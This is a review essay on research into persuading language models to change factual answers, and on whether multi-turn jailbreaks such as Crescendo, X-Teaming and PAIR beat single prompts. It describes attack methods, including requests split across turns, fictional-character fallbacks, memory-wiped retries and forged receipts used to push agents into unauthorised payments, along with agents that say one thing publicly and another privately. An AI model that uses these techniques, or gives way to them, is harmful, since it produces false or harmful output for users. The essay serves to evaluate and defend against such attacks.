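*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* covers much longer exchanges, but its questions concern ethics, safety and politics. In the main experiments, two models discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 potentially unsafe requests. Either they debated from opposite sides, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. The researchers compared a model's stated views, and the action it chose in a related task, before and after the discussion. The table shows how often each changed. The persuasion columns are for attackers that relied on facts and information.

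| Model | Debate, statements | Debate, actions | Persuasion, statements | Persuasion, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

GPT-5's figures include changes of mind about moral dilemmas and unsafe requests, which may be reasonable, so they don't mean that it abandoned most of its correct answers. Claude often refused the unsafe requests, and the researchers note that this made it more likely to convince its partner that the requests were harmful. In those cases, the partner's shift would have been towards caution.

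The researchers tested GPT-5 and Claude in conversations of two to ten rounds. Changes in what the models stated appeared early, as in the exam-question test, but changes in their actions grew substantially as the conversation went on. A travel assistant might call Sydney Australia's capital after two rounds but start booking flights there only several rounds later. If the same pattern holds for facts, a test that only repeats the question will miss part of the later turns' effect. The researchers didn't try putting the same arguments into one long message, so either the turns or the extra material could have caused the growth.

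Long texts can shift models' answers without any debate. In a second set of experiments, six models read political books and other publications and then answered 51 survey questions about policy. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of them, the most of any model, and GPT-OSS-120B on 6.7%, the least. With two conservative texts, the shift generally grew as the reading increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while with two progressive texts it appeared early or hardly at all. The amount of text can therefore matter even without replies, which is another reason to match length when comparing a conversation with a single message.

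The researchers then tested which part of the text caused the shift by hiding up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question. For Grok 4 and a group of conservative texts, the shift was 90% with the full text and between 83% and 90% with the sentences hidden. They conclude that the broader framing of the text matters more than specific information on the topic. But when Grok 4 read only the 50 most relevant sentences from those texts, the shift was again 90%. In this case, either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text was enough to produce about the same shift, so the test doesn't show that framing was the main cause.

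### What persuasion changes inside a model

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that a persuasive message affects. Language models process text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. A head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information forward mostly from the tokens with the most weight.

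They used Farm questions with four options and wrote two versions of each prompt, one with a persuasive passage for a chosen false answer before the options and one with a neutral sentence there instead. They tested open models from four families (Llama-3, Qwen-3, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3) and started with the questions that all four answered correctly after the neutral sentence. From these, they kept for each model the questions on which it gave the chosen false answer after the persuasive passage.

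Their main method is activation patching, which swaps one part of a model's internal computation between two runs. For the question about Australia's capital, it would work as follows:

1. Run the model on the neutral prompt, to which it answers Canberra, and record the output of every head.
2. Run it on the persuasive prompt, to which it answers Sydney.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the output of one head with the recording from the first.
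4. Measure how much the probability of Canberra rises.

Averaged over all the questions, that rise is the component's restoration score:

R(c) = E[ p_correct( Patch(x^pers; c ← a_c(x^clean)) ) − p_correct(x^pers) ].

Here, c is the component, x^pers and x^clean are the persuasive and neutral prompts, a_c is the component's output, and p_correct is the probability of the right option. Because the rest of the persuasive run starts out unchanged, a high score shows that the component helped cause the wrong answer and wasn't merely correlated with it.

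Most components scored close to zero, and a few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. In Llama-3, head 24 in layer 17 mattered most. Restoring its whole output raised the probability of the right answer by about 47 percentage points on average. Restoring only its attention weights, while leaving the information it copied as it was in the persuasive run, raised the probability by about 42 points. The head therefore copies forward the option with the most attention weight and does little reasoning about the evidence. The persuasive passage moves that weight from Canberra to Sydney.

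Sun and colleagues also found that each option's internal representation contains a feature that works like a score, and that the head gives most weight to the option with the highest score. Artificially raising any option's score made the model choose that option more often. Earlier heads change the scores in response to keywords in the persuasive passage, such as the name of the false answer. By replacing those keywords with anonymous terms and swapping the earlier layers' outputs between the original and altered versions, the researchers could weaken or restore the persuasion.

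They also trained a small correction to the heads responsible. On new questions from the same set, it raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points, depending on the model, and preserved more than 95% of the answers that were right without persuasion. Reversing the correction made the models easier to persuade.

In the cases these experiments cover, the model gave the wrong answer after reading a single prompt, so the error doesn't require a conversation or earlier replies to be consistent with. The passage also hasn't erased the fact, because restoring a small part of the computation makes the right answer much more likely again.

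The study doesn't rule out a separate effect of the conversation history. Sun and colleagues describe successful persuasion as a sharp jump from one option to another, with no gradual loss of confidence. But a model that must answer with one of four letters can only switch abruptly, even if the scores behind its choice change gradually. Several turns could each raise Sydney's score a little until it overtakes Canberra's. The same kind of patching could test this in conversations, for example by replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral ones.

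It is also unclear whether the mechanism is specific to argument. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern when they added an instruction to a web document that urged the model to prefer that document over three others. An instruction gives the model no reason to believe anything, so the mechanism may respond to any text that singles out an option. That would fit the strong effect of flat statements. The researchers tested only multiple-choice tasks and leave open whether the same heads matter when a model writes a free-form answer.

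### Wiping the target model's memory

In Cai's SAST-IR test, the attacker makes eight fresh attempts per fact, each with no conversation history. Cai compared five kinds of attacker. The last two columns of the table divide the successful attempts into those the paper classes as real persuasion and those it classes as mere compliance.

| Attacker's method | Facts with at least one success | Persuasion | Compliance |
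|---|---|---|---|
| Random strategies, no memory of earlier attempts | 48 of 50 (96%) | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| One strategy, refined after each failure | 47 of 50 (94%) | 79.1% | 20.9% |
| A new plan after each failure | 46 of 50 (92%) | 83.4% | 16.6% |
| Strategies the attacker invents | 45 of 50 (90%) | 80.1% | 19.9% |
| Refinement and new plans combined | 45 of 50 (90%) | 78.6% | 21.4% |

Cai attributes these high success rates to the absence of refusal inertia. Cai argues that without earlier refusals to be consistent with, the target model has to judge each message afresh and often fails. This could be true, but the experiment doesn't test it. The five methods differ in what the attacker remembers and how it plans, but the target model sees no earlier messages in any of them. To show that memory protects the model, Cai would have needed a comparison in which the same attacker sent eight messages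 in one conversation, which the paper doesn't report.

The extra tries could explain the result even if the missing history didn't help, since eight independent attempts that each work a third of the time would have a 96% chance of at least one success. The attacker that learned nothing from its failures did best, which suggests that varied attempts were enough. The design prevents refusals from carrying over from one attempt to the next. This attacker's rapid early success therefore doesn't show what would happen if refusals could carry over, although Cai writes that it confirms the absence of inertia.

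The ranking of the five methods means little, because the best and worst are only three facts apart. Even if those were the only facts on which the two methods differed, chance alone would favor the same method on all three one time in four. The results suggest that the complex methods brought no large benefit, but they don't show that simple attacks are better.

Cai used one model, DeepSeek-Chat, as attacker, target and judge. The attacker may therefore have been unusually good at writing text that the target would accept, and results for other models could be quite different. The paper also reports no check that the target could answer correctly about the 50 facts at the start, so some of its false answers may not have been changes from correct ones. Cai describes the test as a proof of concept and lists its small size and single model family among its limitations.

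The 96% figure still describes a real situation, because anyone can open a new chat after a failed attempt. An attacker with eight tries can get this model to give a chosen false answer to nearly every question in the set.

### Persuasion and compliance in the wiped-memory test

Cai had the judge label every successful attempt as persuasion if the target model presented the false answer as a fact, or as compliance if the model deferred to the user's request, a hypothetical scenario or the text provided. Cai found less persuasion with the most elaborate attacker (78.6%) than with the random one (84.7%), and calls this a "Complexity Paradox". In Cai's view, simple messages don't look like attacks, while heavily refined ones make the model more cautious, so it gives the false answer without endorsing it.

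The six-point difference is weak evidence for this. Each method produced at most 400 successes, and a single fact could count eight times if the attack always succeeded on it. The success rates also don't follow the methods' complexity very closely. The attacker that refined a single strategy did about as badly as the most elaborate one, and these are the two methods that rework a message after it fails. Reworking may add definitions and special conditions that the target model then repeats in its answer, making the judge more likely to read the answer as compliance.

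The judge's labels are doubtful. Cai prints two attacks in full, and the judge labelled both as persuasion. In one, the attacker claims that "origin country" in this test means the culture that shaped a musician, whatever her place of birth. The target model then gives India as the origin country of the Australian singer Delta Goodrem, and explains that this is the correct label under the definition provided. In the other, the model classifies Christian worship as Islam under an invented cataloguing rule, and again cites that rule. Under Cai's criteria, both replies look more like compliance, since the model never states that Goodrem comes from India in the ordinary sense. If the judge often made this mistake, the true share of persuasion is well below the reported 79% to 85%.

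The count of successes has a similar problem. In the Christian worship example, the target model had already answered "Islam", with much the same proviso, two attempts before the final one. That reply meets the paper's stated rule for a success, but the record lists the attempt as a failure.

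## Do multi-turn jailbreaks beat single prompts, and does that result carry over to facts?

Multi-turn jailbreaks often beat single prompts, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on how the tests are set up. In the two most closely matched tests, the multi-turn attacks led by three and four percentage points. Larger gaps come from tests in which the attacks also differed in wording, selection or number of tries. These results are weak evidence about whether multiple turns also help change a model's factual answers, because much of what makes a conversation useful for jailbreaking, such as hiding the purpose of a request, doesn't help convince a model that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

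### The usual baselines

Researchers normally compare a new attack with a few established ones. Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, starts with harmless messages and gradually steers the conversation towards the forbidden topic. X-Teaming, from 2025, uses several models together to plan an attack, carry it out over a conversation and adapt it when the target model resists.

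In PAIR, from 2023, an attacker model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target model's response. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this finds working prompts within twenty queries. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends this by trying several rewrites at each step and dropping the weaker ones.

PAIR and TAP query the target model repeatedly, but only the attacker has access to the earlier exchanges, as in Cai's test. Twenty queries are therefore twenty separate single-prompt attempts. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists PAIR as a single-turn method.

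The multi-turn methods also retry. According to *TRACE* (2026), a paper on evaluating multi-turn attacks, the released versions of X-Teaming and Crescendo make three attempts at each request, with at most seven turns per attempt for X-Teaming and ten for Crescendo. X-Teaming can therefore send up to 21 messages per request and Crescendo up to 30. These totals are not far from PAIR's twenty, but each of PAIR's messages is a separate attempt.

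### The same request, whole or in pieces

Crescendo is hard to compare with a single prompt because its gradual steering has no natural one-message version. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, avoided this problem by starting from the single prompt. They disguised forbidden requests with a simple word code and sent the resulting text either whole or split across several messages. They tested 382 items on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and graded the replies by hand.

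Single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and multi-turn attacks 24.1%, a difference of roughly a dozen items. The researchers wrote all the messages in advance, so the attacker couldn't respond to the target model's replies. The result therefore shows the effect of splitting a text across turns, with the target model's replies in between, but not what an attacker gains by adapting.

The two formats often succeeded on different items. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. For GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, and a third of the successes worked only as a single prompt. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that developers need to test both formats. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The Claude percentages would be consistent with only 12 successes,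 five of them conversation-only and one single-prompt-only. Even if the researchers sent the same prompt twice, some attacks would succeed once and fail once.

Many attacks failed because the model couldn't decode the request. When it did decode the request, single prompts succeeded 28.7% of the time and conversations 36.1%. This wider gap is harder to interpret because a model may have decoded different items in the two formats.

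*David vs. Goliath* (2026) compared single-message and multi-turn attackers by matching their training rather than their text. One attacker was trained to get an AI agent past its safety rules with a single message, and the other to do so in up to three turns. On the hardest tasks, the single-message attacker's success rate peaked at 73.1% and the multi-turn attacker's at 77.4%. The single-message attacker was allowed much longer messages, but after training it wrote only about 70 tokens, as few as the multi-turn attacker. Extra length and extra turns both seem to have been of little use.

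Conversations condensed into one prompt can also work as well as the originals, as *M2S* found in 2025.

### Larger gaps and looser matches

Early evidence that multi-turn attacks work better than single prompts came from human testers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, from 2024, reports success rates above 70% for people holding conversations, against defences that had kept automated single-turn attacks to single-digit success rates. People may have been better attackers than the automated methods of the time, so the gap could have been large even if both had used one message.

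The broadest recent comparison is *Proprietary Problems* (2026), from the network and security company Cisco. Conley and Chang tested 15 commercial models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
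| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

Amazon's three Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks far better than single prompts. Since a multi-turn attacker can always open with the best single prompt, the multi-turn attacks must have used different material, or Cisco must have counted success differently. The same applies to the models that resisted single prompts better. Every model received the same fixed set of single prompts, while the multi-turn attacker could adapt its messages to each reply. Conley and Chang call their design "comparative rather than causal".

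The multi-turn strategy made less difference on average than the model. Success rates ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo-style gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, while the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 points or more under every strategy. Multi-turn attacks on Grok succeeded half as often with its reasoning mode turned on.

Cisco sells AI Defense, a security product for AI systems, and writes that the findings are meant to inform such products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are unsafe without additional protection. The success labels also came from Cisco's own evaluation process, and Conley and Chang didn't recheck them. Chang argues in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that single-turn scores describe "scenarios that attackers don't use", but attackers can also retry in a new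 chat, which PAIR automates.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *MultiBreak* by using the same forbidden requests in both formats. Their benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns. For the single-turn attacks, a separate attack model, ADV-LLM, wrote one prompt for each request. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns, reaching 44.8 points in one category of request.

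Song and colleagues used the same requests for the conversations and the single prompts, but they kept a conversation for the benchmark only if it had already worked against most of a group of open models. They don't describe such a filter for the single prompts. The 44.8-point gap comes from the five categories in which single prompts had done worst, so it was likely to be large.

In a smaller test in the same paper, the researchers used 50 new requests to compare the original single prompts with conversations written by their trained attacker.

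| Target model | Single prompt | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gaps are much smaller here, and longer conversations did worse than shorter ones on Llama. Even this comparison favours the conversations, because a trained attacker wrote them and nobody optimised the single prompts in the same way.

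Retrying an attack had a larger effect than spreading it over several turns. As scored by one of the two automated judges, MultiBreak's conversations succeeded against the DeepSeek model 26.6% of the time when tried once and 77.9% when tried up to ten times.

### What the extra turns contribute

He et al. tested several established jailbreak methods on three open models, using three sets of forbidden requests. The table shows results for two single-turn and two multi-turn methods, averaged across the three sets.

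| Method | Format | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Single-turn | 29.8% | 26.4% | 4.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single-turn | 71.2% | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| Crescendo | Multi-turn | 55.8% | 21.7% | 8.5% |
| ActorAttack | Multi-turn | 37.3% | 37.0% | 35.4% |

A single-turn method did best on the first two models. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, both single-turn methods almost always failed, while ActorAttack succeeded about as often as it had on the others. One explanation is that OpenAI trained the model well against commonly tested kinds of single prompts but less well against conversations. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 in Cisco's tests would fit this explanation too. If it is right, conversations work better because of gaps in safety training, and there is no reason to expect the same gaps in a model's knowledge of facts such as capital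 cities.

He and colleagues also tested which turns mattered by removing one earlier exchange at a time from successful conversations and having the target model answer the final message again. The attack still worked in 52.9% of cases. In the other 47.1%, the reply was no longer harmful, so the history often made a difference, although some of these changes must be due to chance.

The same test on failed conversations is relevant to Cai's idea that earlier refusals make a model more resistant. Removing an exchange turned a failure into a success in only 5.9% of cases. This is evidence against a strong effect, though other refusals may have remained in the transcript after the removal. The effect may also vary by model. When the target model refused in the first two turns, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could still succeed, while attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did.

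Some methods that allow several turns hardly use them. *PsychJail* (2026), a persuasion attack on safety rules, allows five turns, but its successful attacks averaged between 1.20 and 1.37 turns across four target models. The researchers rewarded the attacker for succeeding early. Its success rate appears in the literature as a multi-turn result, although more than half of the successes came from the first message.

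A multi-turn advantage can also come mostly from one technique. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether AI agents can be persuaded to make unauthorised payments. Attacks with forged receipts succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn cases and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn ones. False claims of authority succeeded in 5 of 18,885 single-turn cases and 13 of 17,666 multi-turn ones, and the remaining categories showed almost no difference. A reader who saw only the overall multi-turn rate could wrongly conclude that the agents were generally more vulnerable in conversation.

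### Permission and knowledge

A model refuses a request by applying a trained rule about what it may do, and the right decision can depend on who is asking and why. A question about dangerous drug doses, for example, may deserve a full answer if it comes from a nurse. Earlier messages can therefore supply a context, true or invented, in which helping would be appropriate. Naming the capital of Australia draws on knowledge instead, and the correct answer is Canberra regardless of who is asking or why.

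Conversations also help jailbreaks by hiding the forbidden request. Gibbs and colleagues designed their multi-turn prompts so that each message looked harmless and the request emerged only from the whole conversation. A persuasion attack gains nothing from hiding its question, since the question about the capital is harmless and the tester asks it openly. The attacker has to make the false answer more convincing, and four pieces of false evidence may do that as well in one message as in four.

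Jailbreaks and factual errors are also scored differently. Deciding whether a reply is harmful enough to count as a jailbreak takes judgment, and automated judges often disagree widely. On the DeepSeek model, MultiBreak's success rate was 83.3% according to one judge and 26.6% according to another. That difference is larger than most of the reported gaps between single prompts and conversations. When Song and colleagues compared judges with human graders on a sample for this model, the first kind of judge agreed with people 77.2% of the time and the second only 13.4%. Factual questions have an answer key, so graders can still misread a reply but don't have to judge how wrong it is.

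An attacker can use a harmful reply even if the model apologises in the next turn, which is a reason to count a jailbreak as successful if it works at any turn. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) nevertheless counts only the final turn, because an any-turn score gives one conversation several tries. The case for scoring the final turn is stronger for factual answers. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital at the second turn and Canberra at the fourth has corrected itself, and an any-turn score ignores that correction, which is part of what the test is meant to measure.

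The jailbreak result could plausibly carry over to facts in part, because a tendency to give users what they want could weaken both refusals and correct answers, and an attacker can exploit an earlier concession in either case. But the success rates don't carry over. Under Tan and colleagues' three-turn method, GPT-4o gave up a far smaller share of its correct answers on safety questions than on exam questions.

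### Essays in defence of falsehoods

*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) studies jailbreaks in which the forbidden output is itself false. One model, the attacker, played a user who wanted a persuasive essay denying an established fact, for example by arguing that the Earth is flat or that vaccines are unsafe. It had five turns, made a new argument in each, and could ask for a fictional character's speech if the target model kept refusing. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 were tested in every combination of attacker and target, with ten conversations per combination on each of six topics.

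The target models wrote the essay in 155 of the 540 conversations, or 29%. The share was 51% for Claude, 24% for Qwen and 11% for Grok. Most of the increase came early, from 6% of conversations at the first turn to 22% by the second and 26% by the third. The attacker could switch to asking for fiction after a refusal, so part of the increase may come from a more acceptable request rather than accumulated argument. A fair single-prompt comparison would ask for the fictional version in the first message.

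Nogueira and colleagues write that the models refuse these essays when asked directly, but in their own data Claude wrote such an essay in 17% of its first replies, before the attacker had answered any objection. Some failures also came from the attacker. As the attacker, Qwen never asked for the essay denying the Holocaust in its opening message, so those conversations provide little evidence about the target models.

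An essay arguing for a false claim doesn't show that the model accepts the claim. Many of the essays were speeches by fictional characters or carried a disclaimer. Claude repeatedly wrote essays denying human-caused climate change but insisted on a note calling them one-sided advocacy, even when the attacker asked several times to remove it. The judge counted these as successes. Nogueira and colleagues say they are measuring "refusal robustness, not truth-tracking", and their score doesn't include a separate question about the facts.

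The results by topic suggest that the models were applying rules about harm. They wrote essays arguing for creationism in 59% of conversations and for a flat Earth in 54%, but for the claim that vaccines are unsafe in 11% and for Holocaust denial in 1%. Even Claude and Grok, which usually or always requested the Holocaust essay, obtained none in 60 conversations. The models are very unlikely to be less certain of the Earth's shape than of the safety of vaccines, but an essay about a flat Earth is less likely to hurt anyone, so a model that weighs harm has less reason to refuse it.

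## When does a wrong answer show that the model was persuaded?

A wrong answer alone doesn't show that the model was persuaded. A model that changes its answer for Australia's capital from Canberra to Sydney may now rate Sydney as more likely to be correct, but it may also be following an instruction, answering a different question or varying at random. A tester can distinguish most of these causes by changing one part of the conversation and asking again. Asking again in a new conversation is a poor test of persuasion, because a model without memory of the earlier conversation should return to its usual answer whether or not it was persuaded.

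### Seven explanations for one answer

Suppose the model first answers Canberra, then switches to Sydney after four messages from the attacker. The table lists what could have happened and what the tester would see in each case. The attack stays in the conversation in every row except the one on random variation.

| Explanation | What the tester would see |
|---|---|
| Changed assessment: the conversation has made Sydney look likelier | The model still gives Sydney when a neutral question asks for its own best answer, and it also places the federal parliament there |
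| Compliance: the user asked for Sydney | It gives Canberra when the tester withdraws the request and asks which city is really the capital |
| Role-play | It gives Canberra when the tester asks for an answer outside the story |
| Redefined question | It gives Canberra when the question specifies the seat of the federal government |
| Deference: the user's word is enough | A bare "it's Sydney" from the user works as well as evidence, and the same claim from somebody else doesn't |
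| Random variation | The answer changes just as often when the tester deletes the attack and asks again |
| Reasonable update on false evidence | Independent, credible sources move the model, while poor or repeated ones don't, and it returns to Canberra on learning that the evidence is forged |

Several of these can be true at once, and the last is a special case of the first. Kazakhstan moved its capital in 1997, so a notice that Australia has just done the same isn't absurd. A model without web access can't check the notice, and a careful person who couldn't check it might also change their answer.

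It is easy to miss that a question has been redefined, because the model may still have all its facts right. In an example from *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, GPT-4o-mini first answers, correctly according to the answer key, that the film *The Terminal* was based on a true story. The attacker insists that the film is fiction, and the researchers record a changed belief after the fourth message. But the model says throughout that a real Iranian refugee's experiences inspired the film. It only changes its answer on whether "inspired by" counts as "based on". In another example, the model stops calling Tolkien's elves immortal after the attacker points out that they can be killed, a fact the model had already mentioned.

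Researchers can vary the quality of the evidence to identify a reasonable update. Several independent sources should move a model more than one source reworded several times. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models sets of documents that all contradicted their initial answers. DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer in 67.6% of cases when the documents contained distinct evidence and in 76.5% when they paraphrased a single document. At least some of those changes can't have been reasonable updates, even though the model had documents to cite.

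*BeliefScope* (2026) varies evidence and social pressure independently within matched sets of prompts to separate their effects. It also warns that an average effect of evidence close to zero can hide large shifts in opposite directions on different questions.

Models also defer to users in more than one way. Huang and Zhang used 240 moral questions, which have no answer key, to compare users who state the opposite opinion with users who only dispute the answer, with neither offering an argument. GPT-5-mini moved by 38.1 percentage points under a fairly confident opinion but by only 4.7 under a mild challenge, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13.1 and 21.7. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, so results from one kind poorly predict results from the other.

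If models weigh an argument, its length should matter. In *Who Flips?* (2026), the average flip rate stayed between 48.4% and 50.2% however long the counterargument was, while rates for individual models differed by up to 80 percentage points. This suggests deference, though the longer arguments may have added little of substance. Kim and Khashabi, by contrast, found that a full line of reasoning changed far more answers than an alternative answer given without reasoning.

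### Changes without any argument

A model can contradict itself even when nobody is arguing with it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro answered a geography question correctly in eight of ten runs, but answered a variant of it correctly in only three of ten. In the seven wrong runs, the reasoning was right until the final yes or no. A tester who asked the first version before an attack and the second after it could easily mistake the difference for persuasion.

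A correct first answer may also be a lucky one. Suppose a model names Canberra three times in ten and Sydney the other seven. If it happens to answer Canberra first, a later switch to Sydney is a return to its usual answer. Huang and Zhang created this situation by putting one of the model's own rarer answers into the transcript. When the user then expressed a fairly confident opinion for the opposite answer, nine of ten models moved back towards their usual answer by 32.5 to 76.8 points, and the wording of the opinion made almost no difference. Asking each question several times before the attack reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since even 21 identical answers are compatible with a 13% chance of a different one.

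Pressure also has much more effect on answers that were already unsettled. When shown the same opinion, the models moved about 40 points further on questions they had answered inconsistently across repeated runs than on questions they had answered the same way every time. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on its ten most divided questions and by 25.5 points overall. It still moved by 17.5 points on questions it had always answered the same way, so prior uncertainty can't explain the whole effect. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger case, in which Qwen2.5 gave way to aggressive group pressure more than 60% of the time even when it had been nearly certain.

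The kind of question affects how often a random change of answer looks like a successful attack. On a yes-or-no question, every such change produces the answer the attacker wants, but few do when the attacker wants one particular city or person. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), groups of ten AI agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. Without an attacker, only 0.6% of the agents ended with the false answer the researchers had chosen, though the researchers had already removed questions on which a screening model often gave that answer.

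### What the available measures miss

The simplest measure is the model's reply to the attacker. In Farm, ChatGPT's replies often showed more agreement than its separate answers did. Huang and colleagues found the reverse in groups of agents where one or three attackers repeated a false answer. After every round, they asked each of the other agents for its answer in a separate call hidden from the group. With three attackers, the agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When an agent gave the false answer privately without endorsing it publicly, it usually ignored the claim or hedged in the group.

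The agents were still exposed to the attack when they gave these private answers, because their input included the last five rounds of discussion and the question asked for an answer based on their knowledge and the discussion. One agent answered "Based on the discussion", which could just be a report of what others had written. The researchers therefore also asked agents for their own view, and the false answers persisted. This makes it less likely that the agents were only reporting what others had written, but it doesn't show whether they deferred to the others or reasonably updated their views.

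A public reply can overstate, as well as understate, how much an agent's private answers have changed. In a workplace debate described in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), an agent publicly switched to supporting a promotion but kept objecting to it off the record.

Stated confidence is no more dependable. In the example about Tolkien's elves, GPT-4o-mini rated its confidence 5 out of 5 for the right answer, 4 after switching answers, and 5 again one message later. A tester who compared only the first and last scores would see no change.

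A model's answer probabilities can shift before its answer changes. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* adds a yes-or-no question to a copy of the conversation and measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with "yes" or "no", while the original conversation continues without the question. But the probability that a model will write "Sydney" can differ from the probability it assigns to Sydney being the capital. A firm instruction to write "Sydney" could bring the first close to 100% without changing the second.

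Yes-or-no questions have a further weakness, because Huang and Zhang found that pressure makes models more inclined to answer "no" whatever the question. They measure this by asking the question in two opposite forms. For the capital of Australia, the bias would be

β = P(yes | "Is it Canberra?") + P(yes | "Is it Sydney?") − 1.

A consistent model that considers only these two cities says yes to exactly one of the questions, so β is zero. Suppose that under pressure a model says yes to Canberra 60% of the time and to Sydney 10% of the time, so β is −0.3. A tester would report 40% wrong answers after asking only about Canberra, but 10% after asking only about Sydney.

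Testers can also ask questions that depend on the attacked fact, such as where Australia's parliament sits. Kim and Cho did this for axioms and found that a model could reject an axiom and still reason correctly with it. If a model also places the parliament in Sydney, the error has spread beyond the attacked fact. The model could still be role-playing, since it can keep a fictional Australia consistent.

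A stricter version of the same idea is to check later behaviour. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) checks an agent's stance before the persuasion, just after it and at the end of a separate task, and counts only changes that last. Before the task, however, the researchers ask the agent to commit to the new stance, restate it in its own words and name a consideration it would apply in future. Those statements stay in the agent's input, so a lasting change may only show that the agent is being consistent with the commitment it was asked to make.

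### Asking again without the attack

A fresh-context check means asking the model the original question in a conversation that doesn't contain the attack. With a person, this would distinguish persuasion from politeness, because someone who agreed with a salesman only to be polite will say so once the salesman has left.

An attack affects a chat model only through the text in its context, or as Huang and colleagues put it, "an agent's state is its context". Without that text or any stored memory, the model receives the same input as before the attack, so it is as likely to answer Sydney as it was then. A model that was persuaded will go back to answering Canberra, and so will one that was complying or playing a role. The change back shows that the model can still produce the right answer, but it doesn't show that the earlier answer was insincere.

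If the model gives Sydney more often in new conversations after the attack than it did before, there are several possible causes:

- The difference is due to chance, because the tester asked too few times.
- A memory feature saved something from the attack and added it to the new conversation.
- The tester's program didn't fully clear the history or left a changed system prompt in place.
- The provider updated the model between the two checks.
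- The provider trained the model on conversations that included the attack.

Saved memories and training would be lasting and potentially serious effects of the attack. They still wouldn't show why the model answered "Sydney" in the original conversation, since a saved note that the user prefers "Sydney" could lead to the same answer later. To detect a model update, the tester can repeat the check on questions that nobody attacked.

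*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* probably doesn't use a fresh-context check, though it appears to. Its program gives the model a separate yes-or-no prompt, reads the answer from the probability of the first word and, as in Farm, keeps this exchange out of the history. An appendix says the prompt repeats the question "without persuasion context" to verify "genuine belief change".

The attack was almost certainly still in the input, because politer messages clearly lowered Llama-3.2-3B's flip rate, and wording could not have had that effect if the attack had been absent. The phrase probably means only that the checking prompt contained no new argument. Like the check in Farm, this one separates the model's answer from its reply to the attacker, but it can't establish that a belief changed.

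That separation is still useful. In the conversation about *The Terminal*, the model's replies began with "No" from the first turn, but the check recorded a change only at the fourth. After the fourth turn, the researchers asked the original question again without further persuasion. In the runs with confidence scores, almost none of the answers that had survived all four turns changed. But these were the most resistant answers, so the result may not hold for the rest.

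### Can judges recognise persuasion?

Some studies have a judge model read and label the reply. Cai used this method to divide successful attacks into persuasion and compliance. Researchers usually report agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

Raters agree closely when the label is clear-cut. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow research integrity norms, two judge models reached a kappa of 0.94, and three people reached 0.88 on a similar measure. Huang and colleagues had a second judge relabel 200 private answers as true, false, mixed or uncertain, and obtained a kappa of 0.82. Correcting for the disagreements lowered their final rate of false answers with three attackers only slightly, from 60.5% to 57.8%.

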